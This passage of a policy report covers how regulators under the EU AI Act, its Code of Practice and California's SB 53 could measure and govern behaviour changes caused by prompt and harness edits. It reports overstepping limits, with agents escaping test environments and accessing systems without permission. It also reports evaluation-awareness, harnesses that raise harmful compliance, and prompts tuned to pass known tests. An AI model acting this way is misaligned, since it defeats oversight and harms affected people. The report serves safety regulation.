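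## How could a regulator measure whether behaviour has changed enough to matter?

Under the AI Act, much depends on whether a change is significant or affects a system's compliance, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either. The Joint Research Centre study by Pacchiardi and colleagues comes closest to an official method, offering two ways to compare an altered model with the original. Both use a model's answers, so a regulator could also apply them to a new prompt or harness, although the study does not treat these as changes to the model.

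### Comparing abilities and comparing answers

The method they prefer compares abilities. A tester gives both models tasks of graded difficulty and estimates the level each model reaches on several broad cognitive abilities (they suggest four). If $C_{o,i}$ is the original's level on ability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's, the distance between the models is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

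Suppose the original model reaches levels 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5, and the altered model reaches 3.5, 4.0, 2.0 and 3.7. The distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest difference, here 0.5, but chose the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. If another update moves the model 0.8 further the same way, its total distance from the original is 2.0.

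The other method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

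$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ the average probabilities they give to the correct option. So $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. (The Commission study misprints the last denominator.)

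In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, the original model gets 80 right, the altered model gets 70 right, and they choose the same option 75 times. If each model's chosen answer is treated as certain, the agreement expected by chance is $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.58$, and CAPA is $(0.75 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) \approx 0.40$. A CAPA of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

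When CAPA is calculated from probabilities instead of chosen answers, an unchanged model can score far below 1 against itself. If the model always assigns a probability of 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the three others, $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ both equal 0.52 and CAPA is 0. A regulator would therefore need the original model's score against itself as the reference point.

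Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability profile to CAPA because the Act defines GPAI models by their wide range of tasks, and a profile captures broad changes. CAPA depends heavily on which questions the tester picks, and covering everything would take an impractical number of them. The profile also reuses tests that they propose for deciding whether a model is a GPAI model at all. They consider the threshold for either method a policy choice and do not set one. Knowing how many altered models each threshold would catch would help with that choice, but they had no data on this.

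### Steady abilities, collapsing refusals

A regulator who looks only at a model's ability profile can miss a dangerous change. When Lee and colleagues put GPT-5.2 in the Biomni harness, its score on 50 hard science questions rose from 62% to 70%, a difference of four questions that chance could easily explain. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 2% to 24%.

CAPA would do no better on the science questions. It could detect the change if the tester used harmful requests and treated "refuse" and "comply" as the two options. But neither CAPA nor the ability distance shows which way behaviour changed, so a model that starts refusing can get the same score as one that stops.

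What is missing is a measure of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, as opposed to capability, which is what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this for future work. Three of them later contributed to a formal model by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability should never hurt, but a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. An assistant with too little caution helps poisoners, and one with too much turns chemists away. Each task therefore has a band, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, in which a model with propensity $\theta$ is likely to do well:

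$$P(\text{success}) = A\;\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The tester finds the $\theta$ that best fits the model's successes and failures.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave 12 models system prompts at seven levels, ranging, for example, from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, although the weights never changed. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o only partly followed prompts about introversion (a correlation of 0.60).

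*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism, but not for refusing harmful requests. The items also look immature. When an AI model judged each item's band (a range of levels) without seeing the intended one, it matched the intended band exactly for only 30.5% of items, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

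For refusals, a regulator would have to build its own measure. The measure would need harmful requests of varying kind and severity, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests on the same subjects, which it should answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth's two refusal rates, one for unsafe requests and one for safe ones, would be a reasonable start.

### A before-and-after test

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats such a test like a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice for the same object. Kaplan mostly studied retraining, but the procedure adapts easily to a change of prompt or harness:

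1. Keep the weights fixed, and record the prompt, tools, filters, temperature and reasoning setting of both versions.
2. Put the same requests to the old and new versions on the same servers in the same period. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.
3. Collect several answers to each request, and run the old version twice to see how much it differs from itself.
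4. Have one scorer grade all the answers without knowing which version produced them.
5. Compare the difference with a margin chosen in advance.

Switching off a model's reasoning can make it give harmful answers much more often. Kaplan retrained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. The retrained model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off, although its weights were the same. If a firm switched reasoning off to save money, a test run with reasoning on would not detect the added danger.

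The scoring method can decide the result too. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have changed four of five findings, and reversed some of them. However, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to the judges' own. Kaplan argues that a constant bias cancels out when the same judge scores both versions, unless the judge can't detect the change at all.

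Testers also have to decide beforehand how to combine repeated answers, because a firm that could choose after seeing the results would report the measure that made its system look safer. Lee and colleagues rephrased harmful requests in the past tense and put them to GPT-5.6-Luna with and without the STELLA harness. The harness lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 26.7% to 22.7%, but raised the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in three attempts from 36% to 40%.

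The margin separates a detectable change from one that matters. The 0.8-point drops that Gringras measured were well inside the 2-point margin, but they were statistically significant because tens of thousands of answers make even trivial differences detectable. Small tests can miss changes that matter, so if a change counts only when a test detects it, a firm benefits from running as few requests as possible. Requiring the firm to show that any rise is below the margin seems to create a better incentive, because a small test makes that harder to show.

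### How many requests?

Suppose the regulator wants to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. With different requests for each version and one answer per request, each version needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0475)}{0.03^2} \approx 586$$

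Using the same requests for both versions can reduce this. Let $q$ be the share of requests whose outcome changes in either direction and $\delta$ the rise, here 0.03:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the new version fulfils every request the old one did plus another 3% of requests, $q = 0.03$ and about 254 requests are enough. If the two versions' outcomes are unrelated, $q = 0.068$ and the number needed is again 586. A regulator won't know $q$ in advance, so it should plan for close to 600 requests. These numbers are approximate, and exact tests need somewhat more requests.

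Few existing tests are this large. Kaplan's test, with 35 harmful requests, could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models whose benchmark scores were no more than two points apart. For six pairs, none of four statistical tests found a significant difference. For the seventh, the four tests disagreed, so the choice of statistical test also belongs in the plan.

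Repeated answers help if good requests are scarce. With $k$ answers per request, the variance of the measured change is

$$\frac{B + W/k}{n}$$

where $B$ reflects real differences between requests and $W$ the randomness of the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that $W$ is usually larger than $B$. If it is four times as large, 200 requests with four answers each are as precise as 500 with one. The total number of answers rises from 500 to 800, though, so repetition saves expert time in writing requests but costs more computing.

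Showing that behaviour has not changed much takes a similar effort, and the number of requests needed depends largely on the margin chosen. If the true rate stays at 2%, a firm needs roughly 270 requests per version to show that any rise is below 3 percentage points, and about 2,400 to show that it is below 1 percentage point. These figures again assume different requests for each version, an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of wrongly passing.

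### Small changes that add up

The hypothetical hiring system that lost half a point of accuracy with each prompt edit is an example of what drug researchers call bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied how bio-creep arises when developers update medical software. In one simulation, each update to a diagnostic program worsened one of two accuracy measures by half the permitted margin and improved the other by a quarter of that margin. The measure that worsened alternated from one update to the next.

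In an example using refusals and a margin of 5 points, one update would lower the refusal rate for harmful requests by 2.5 points and raise the answer rate for harmless ones by 1.25 points. The next update would lower the answer rate for harmless requests by 2.5 points and raise the refusal rate for harmful ones by 1.25 points. Each pair of updates would therefore lower both rates by 1.25 points. After 20 updates, the product would be 12.5 points worse on both measures, although no single update exceeded the margin.

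Comparing each version with the one first assessed prevents this creep, but if the product becomes much safer after that assessment, later updates can undo all of the improvement and still pass. Feng and colleagues controlled the creep by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. They also limited the total risk of wrong approvals over a series of tests, because this risk grows with each test. If 20 bad updates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

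The stricter rule can lower average performance. In a simulation where updates alternately improved and worsened the program, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because its looser tests let more improvements through. The looser rule may suit a shopping assistant, but a regulator would probably want the stricter one for an agent that can order chemicals.

### Who writes the requests?

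The provider knows its product best but has an interest in easy test requests. It could describe the product's uses and risks, while an independent body writes the requests and keeps them secret. If the provider knew the requests, it could use an automatic search such as GEPA to find a prompt that does well on them, or list them in the system prompt.

Developers can fit a product to its test even when they act in good faith. Kaplan cites an experiment in which further safety training with chat-style questions made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but it kept misbehaving in agent tasks. Testers should therefore send their requests through the real harness with the real tools, and replace the requests after use.

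A regulator should keep results for different kinds of harm separate, because a combined score can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after harmful retraining, although the score for self-interested behaviour fell by about 18 points. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 out of 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a product.

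Change is harder to measure in models that recognise tests. According to Kaplan, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. If a model recognises the test equally well before and after a change, some of the distortion may cancel out. But a new prompt can alter how suspicious a request looks. A question about making a solvent more toxic is out of place in a delivery assistant but fairly ordinary in one for trained chemists. In Kaplan's experiments, the most test-like questions showed at least as much drift as the others, which is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out. Requests adapted from real conversations would look more natural, but using them would mean some loss of privacy for users.

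### When the prompt changes every day

Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. Testing two versions on 586 requests, with three answers to each, takes 3,516 runs per change. At one cent per chat answer, that would cost about $35. At 50 cents per long agent task, it would cost nearly $1,800, or about $640,000 a year for a firm that edits its prompt daily. Daily testing at the 5% significance level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year if behaviour never changed.

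A less demanding plan is to screen every edit with about 50 requests and run the full test on a schedule, or whenever the firm changes tools, permissions or safety instructions. The small screen would very probably catch a rise as large as Biomni's, but it would usually miss one from 2% to 5%, so a moderately harmful prompt can stay in use until the next full test. The screen should also cover edits that look harmless, since irrelevant trivia in a prompt was enough to severely impair GPT-5 Mini's mathematics.

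### Writing the change down

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose a standard "transition report" for changes in behaviour. They say that behaviour has shifted when

$$|B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}})| > \varepsilon_B$$

where $B$ is a measured behaviour, $M_{\text{pre}}$ and $M_{\text{post}}$ are the versions before and after, and $\varepsilon_B$ is a threshold that depends on the use.

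Their worked example is a small Qwen model that they retrained on bad medical advice. Its rate of recommending urgent care in 93 emergencies fell from 29.0% to 10.8%, a drop of 18.2 points, which exceeds their threshold of 10. The rate did not fall in a control copy that they retrained on good advice. Their report identifies the models, records the shift, locates it inside the network, presents the evidence on causes and controls, suggests a remedy, and lists the records, limitations, open questions and relevant laws. The report states that it does not establish compliance.

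Prompt changes that left the weights alone also shifted behaviour. Three examples of overconfident diagnoses in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model added an average of 0.56 phrases such as "you most likely have" per answer, above an assumed threshold of 0.4. Ten examples about non-medical tasks such as debugging code and planning projects added an average of 0.49 cautionary phrases per medical answer.

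Outsiders cannot look inside a closed model, so the section on locating the change would shrink. For a prompt this is a smaller loss, because a firm can delete one sentence at a time and run the test again. The chemical firm's report on its rewritten instructions might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | New instructions for trained chemists; same weights, tools and filters; reasoning on |
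| Behaviour and margin | Harmful requests fulfilled; at most 3 points above the assessed version |
| Result | 12 of 600 before, 30 of 600 after (20 newly fulfilled, 2 newly refused) |
| Size of the rise | 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 24 of 300 before, 9 of 300 after |
| Control | 13 of 600 harmful requests fulfilled with neutral text of the same length |
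| Likely cause | 16 of 600 fulfilled after deleting the line about leaving out warnings |
| Records | Both prompts, all requests and answers, scorer version |
| Open questions | Reasoning off; longer conversations |

The rise is almost certainly real, but the interval includes values above and below the 3-point margin. The firm therefore fails if it has to show that the rise is below the margin, but passes if the regulator has to show that the rise is above it.

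## What must providers do when only the prompts or orchestration change?

The AI Act does not require the chemical firm to test its new prompt before use or write a report on it, because the firm has not become a model provider and its assistant is not high-risk. Most of the Act's continuing duties fall on the AI company that supplies the model. Some of these duties can require new work when the model's behaviour or use changes, even if nobody has created a new model.

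### Documentation for companies that build on the model

Under Article 53, providers of GPAI models must write technical documentation for the authorities and separate documentation for companies that build products on the model. According to the European Commission, the documentation for companies covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, necessary tools and training data. Providers must offer it without being asked and keep it up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

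The duty concerns the model's capabilities and limitations, so a provider that edits its own system prompt mainly has to update the documentation when the edit makes it wrong. Suppose the AI company changes its hidden system prompt so that the model refuses most questions about toxic chemicals. The documented limitations are then out of date, and the chemical firm needs to know because its assistant may stop giving safe-handling advice. An edit that made the tone friendlier would probably require no update. The firm's own edits don't affect this documentation, and Article 53 doesn't require the firm to tell the AI company about them.

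### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details in its safety and security chapter. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the Commission.

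The Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it may show compliance by other adequate means. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms in its recitals that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

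The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. It does not bind the chemical firm or cover AI systems as such. However, Samwald and colleagues accept that a model's effects depend on its surroundings. Signatories should therefore consider the architecture of the systems that will use the model, the software around it and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee these.

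### Testing with realistic harnesses

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model, and again when certain changes occur. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets two minimum standards for drawing out the model's capabilities during testing. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the conditions in which it is expected to be used, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Those conditions include products that the signatory plans or is considering for the model, as well as existing products built on similar models if the signatory knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

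A provider that tested only the bare model would therefore fall short. The harnesses that made GPT-5.5 much easier to attack in Lee and colleagues' tests were public, so a provider would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable. The required tests have to address systemic risks, though, such as help with chemical weapons, and help with making one compound more toxic may not count as a systemic risk.

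Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger point can depend on time, on how much computation the model may use when answering, or on its "affordances", which include access to tools and to other AI models. These lighter tests do not have to meet the standard for realistic harnesses, so a provider could check a new prompt with a short automated test and still follow the Code, even though the test could easily miss what the prompt does in an agent.

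Repeating the full evaluation for every edit would be impractical. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for evaluating most systemic risks, and a provider may change its prompts several times in that period.

### Does a new system prompt require a new Model Report?

Before releasing a model, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the systemic risks acceptable. It must also include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that this turns an existing practice into a commitment, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish accounts of how they want their models to behave.

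Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, which could come from further training, "access to additional tools" or more computation per answer. Another is an actual or expected material change in how people use the model or in its "integrations into AI systems". Serious incidents, near misses and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests also count.

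New tools, more computation per answer and a new kind of agent can therefore all require an update. System prompts are not mentioned, but these are only examples. Anthropic's leaking experiment with Claude Opus 4 showed that a prompt can change a propensity, and a change that large in a widely used product would be hard to call immaterial.

The edit must also bear on the provider's case for accepting a systemic risk. These are some likely outcomes:

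- Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short would not have required an update, because it affected quality and had no evident connection to systemic risk.
- If a provider deleted an instruction that its Model Report relied on to prevent help with chemical weapons, it would need an update.
- An edit like the one that made Grok praise Hitler is harder to classify. Hateful content is among the risks signatories must consider, but it is not one of the four they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

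If a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the update and a new full assessment before releasing the change. The Code's glossary treats configurations with different tools or safeguards as different versions of the same model, which weakens the objection that editing a prompt does not change "a model". A signatory may therefore have to reassess a version even when there is no new model. However, the Act's own definitions take precedence over the glossary.

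Even a complete Model Report can contain an outdated prompt. A signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due within a month. Anthropic's limit on Claude Code's answers lasted four days, so a similar instruction could be added and removed between reports. The Code also refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, although a provider may use different prompts in its chat product, its programming agent and its service for developers.

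### Reporting incidents

The AI Office may learn of a harmful prompt only after an incident. Signatories must send an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines apply even if the model contributed only indirectly.

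Later reports must analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. A provider cannot do this properly if it has overwritten the prompt that was in use at the time. Samwald and colleagues want signatories to record relevant information before incidents happen because much of it may otherwise be lost.

If the chemical firm's agents helped someone commit a fatal poisoning, the AI company would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved, but it might not learn this for months. The firm would have no duty under the AI Act to report the death, because the Act's reporting duty for products covers only high-risk systems. The Code requires signatories to tell companies that build on their models how to report incidents, but it cannot make those companies report them.

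### Who owes what in the running example

The table applies to models that carry systemic risk and whose providers have signed the Code. It covers duties under the AI Act and the Code, not under criminal or chemicals law.

| Product | AI company | Chemical firm | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | Supplies documentation; assesses and limits systemic risk; reports serious incidents | Tells people they are dealing with an AI; marks generated text as such; supports its staff's AI literacy | Private users: nothing. Businesses: AI literacy, if they count as deployers |
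| New instructions for trained chemists | Usually nothing new; its tests should already include people who prompt skilfully for harmful answers | The same | The same |
| Agent with chemistry tools | Tests with comparable tools and harnesses; updates its report if such agents materially change the risk | The same; checks that no new use is high-risk | The same |
| Team of agents | The same, plus risks from models interacting | The same, for the whole team | The same |

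The firm's duties hardly change from one product to the next, although the team of agents could be far more dangerous than the plain assistant. The AI company has more to do, but it may not know what the firm has built. The Code requires it to keep a detailed description of how its model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as" it is aware of this. One chemical firm's website is also unlikely to change a risk that the AI company assesses across the whole EU. If thousands of firms adopted the same harness, the AI company would have much stronger reason to update its report.

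In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS advises companies like the chemical firm to document how they built the model into their product, deal with its known limitations, and record why they are not model providers. A page per major version would probably be enough for the chemical firm.

Some prompt edits can break the law. Regulation 2026/1744 adds a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A recital lists "safe prompt design and output controls, runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, next to refusal training and filters. If an image service depends on its prompt to block this material, deleting a few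 lines of that prompt could therefore bring the service under the ban, whether or not it is high-risk.

### When one company supplies both the model and the product

A company that supplies both a model and a product built on it has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. OpenAI does this with the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Anthropic with the Claude models and Claude Code. Such a company can't claim not to know its own product's prompt. Signatories that offer products built on their own models must monitor the models as part of those products.

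Regulation 2026/1744 also changes who supervises these products. The AI Office already had exclusive authority over GPAI models. It now has exclusive authority over AI systems built on those models if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions such as areas that have specialised supervisors. Its authority extends to deployers within the group. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these powers began to apply.

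The Commission has similar powers over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok is also in this category because it runs inside the social network X. For such systems, the first step is the risk assessment that the platform must already do under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The AI Office can ask for information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, impose fines and order products off the market. If ChatGPT's behaviour changed dangerously, the AI Office could investigate the weights, the prompt and the filters without first deciding which of them belonged to the model. That decision could still matter later, because the office must show that the company broke a specific duty, and few duties apply to a product that is neither high-risk nor prohibited.

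The chemical firm, by contrast, bought its model from an unrelated company. A national authority supervises the firm's product, while the AI Office supervises the model. After a fatal poisoning, the two regulators would have to work out together whether the firm's harness, the AI company's testing or both were at fault.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit.

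The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. The chemical firm could use the last of these if the AI company changed its hidden prompt and left the documentation out of date. (Mätzler's company represents model providers, so he saw the process from their side.)

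The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a recent Anthropic model accessed three other organisations without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

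*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission wanted more information and asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It apparently has not yet done so or fined anyone under these rules. Nothing public suggests that an edited prompt caused either incident, so nobody knows how the AI Office would treat such an edit. But both incidents involved agents acting through software and networks, and the AI Office asked about monitoring and external tests as well as the models.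 A provider that kept records only of its models' weights would struggle to answer such questions.

### A gate for every change

Providers can manage prompt and harness edits the way careful software companies manage updates. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a strict version of this approach for lending, where credit scoring of individuals is high-risk. A program proposes changes to an agent's instructions, tool logic and how its parts fit together, but nobody may retrain the model. Every proposal must pass an automatic gate, which records its decision before any change goes live. Each record includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting or reordering entries later leaves a trace.

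The simulated agent decides whether to flag a loan case because of who owns the borrower. A regulator then reinterprets the rules, for example by raising the ownership share that matters from 25% to 40%, and the old harness starts flagging too many cases. The gate checks each proposed repair against past cases. Let $b$ be the number of errors that the proposal fixes, $c$ the number of new errors of the same kind that it introduces, and $n$ the number of cases where such an error is possible. The gate admits the proposal only if

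$$\frac{b-c}{n} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}} > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r}{m} \le 0.005$$

where $m$ is the number of cases the old harness got right and $r$ the number of those that the new one would get wrong. In words, the improvement must be larger than chance would easily explain, and the change may spoil at most 0.5% of what already worked.

One proposal was to stop treating a formal designation, such as a place on a sanctions list, as grounds for flagging an owner. Across 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9). But it also got 864 of 6,696 previously correct cases wrong (12.9%), so it failed the gate.

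Across 90 simulated runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of these increased errors on past cases the gate had not seen. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any change that reduced visible errors in recent cases. This check admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so false alarms were much easier to see than missed cases, and flagging less looked like an improvement.

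The chemical firm has the same problem. Its sales staff hear complaints from chemists the assistant turns away, but not from poisoners it helps. A firm that edits its prompt in response to complaints will tend to make the assistant more permissive, unless it also tests harmful requests. In the invented test of the firm's new instructions, the assistant turned away fewer legitimate customers but fulfilled 20 (3.4%) of the 588 harmful requests it used to refuse. If the firm applied the 0.5% limit to harmful requests separately, the gate would reject the new prompt.

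The gate can reject correct repairs. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. People therefore have to write down the new rule and relabel the old cases first. In the most difficult setting, the 0.5% limit also blocked the correct repair in half of the runs. Raising the limit to 1% fixed this without letting in harmful changes.

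The study used a fixed rule with 2% random errors in place of the agent, and a random search over a short list of edits in place of the program that proposes changes, so it involved no language model. In the cases that needed a new component, the list already contained the right one. All the data were synthetic, and the study included no fairness test or examiner review. The finding that the gate admitted no harmful changes is weaker than it sounds, because the unseen cases closely resembled the ones the gate used. The experiment is good evidence that judging changes by visible complaints is dangerous, but it does not show that such a gate would catch a harmful sentence in a real system prompt.

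Akhtyamov argues that a fixed list of permitted edits and a fixed gate could help a provider of a high-risk system plan changes in advance, so that they do not count as substantial modifications. This is plausible for numerical settings and interchangeable components, but less convincing for free text, because a provider cannot describe every possible sentence before release.

### What a firm can do now

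The firm should save the prompt together with the tools, permissions, filters, settings and exact model version, and log which combination produced each answer. Keeping these records takes little effort, and neither the firm nor an authority can reconstruct an incident from the prompt's version number alone.

Before full release, the firm can run its harmful and harmless test requests through the complete product, then give the new version to a small share of users. Someone other than the person who wants the change should approve it. Similarly, the Code requires that a signatory's head of risk monitoring not also run product development. An approval step works only if nobody can bypass it. In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed one to change Grok's prompt.

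Rollback means restoring the whole saved combination, since an old prompt may behave differently with new tools. The firm should rehearse this and decide beforehand which results will trigger it. Rollback will not cancel orders an agent has already placed, and notes may remain in its memory, so the firm also needs a way to stop the agent and clear its memory.

Contracts can cover some of what the Act leaves out. The AI company could require the firm to keep certain safety instructions, ask before connecting tools that buy or make chemicals, and report serious incidents within a day or two. The firm could ask for notice before the AI company changes the model, its hidden system message or its filters. Akhtyamov's design cannot prevent a provider from changing a hosted model while the harness stays the same, and Akhtyamov suggests regularly running a fixed set of test prompts to detect such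 changes. The firm should run these tests even if the contract requires notice, because Anthropic did not at first recognise the effects of its own changes to Claude Code.

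## How do other laws define such a change?

The chemical firm's AI supplier also sells the same model in the United States, where several laws use terms close to the EU's, such as "substantially modified". Some leave the terms undefined, and others define them by how people use a product. Older product-safety rules mostly judge a software change by its effect on a product's risk or purpose, so a prompt edit can count under them without changing the weights.

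### California leaves the definition to developers

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, it covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The act's twelve defined terms do not include "substantially modified".

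Someone arguing that prompts should count could first cite California's act, which defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU Act uses almost the same words for an AI *system*. California's act also defines "model weight" separately and uses that term where only the weights matter, for example in the rules on reporting tampering. The legislature could have used the same term here if it had wanted only new weights to trigger a report.

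Two other definitions support the opposite view, that modifying a model means retraining it, but they don't settle the question. To deploy a model means to make it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This lists modifying a model separately from combining it with software, which is what a harness does. The compute threshold also counts "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and both named examples change weights.

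The threshold counts all this compute, so a model that took $9\times10^{25}$ operations to pretrain and another $2\times10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning has a total of $1.1\times10^{26}$ and is a frontier model. The model in the earlier compute example, at $3\times10^{25}$, would carry systemic risk in the EU but fall below California's threshold, so suppose from here on that the AI company's model is larger. The chemical firm would not become a frontier developer by writing a prompt. Apparently, the firm itself would have to use more than $10^{26}$ operations for training, whereas the EU's guidelines set the threshold for a downstream modifier at a third of the original model's compute.

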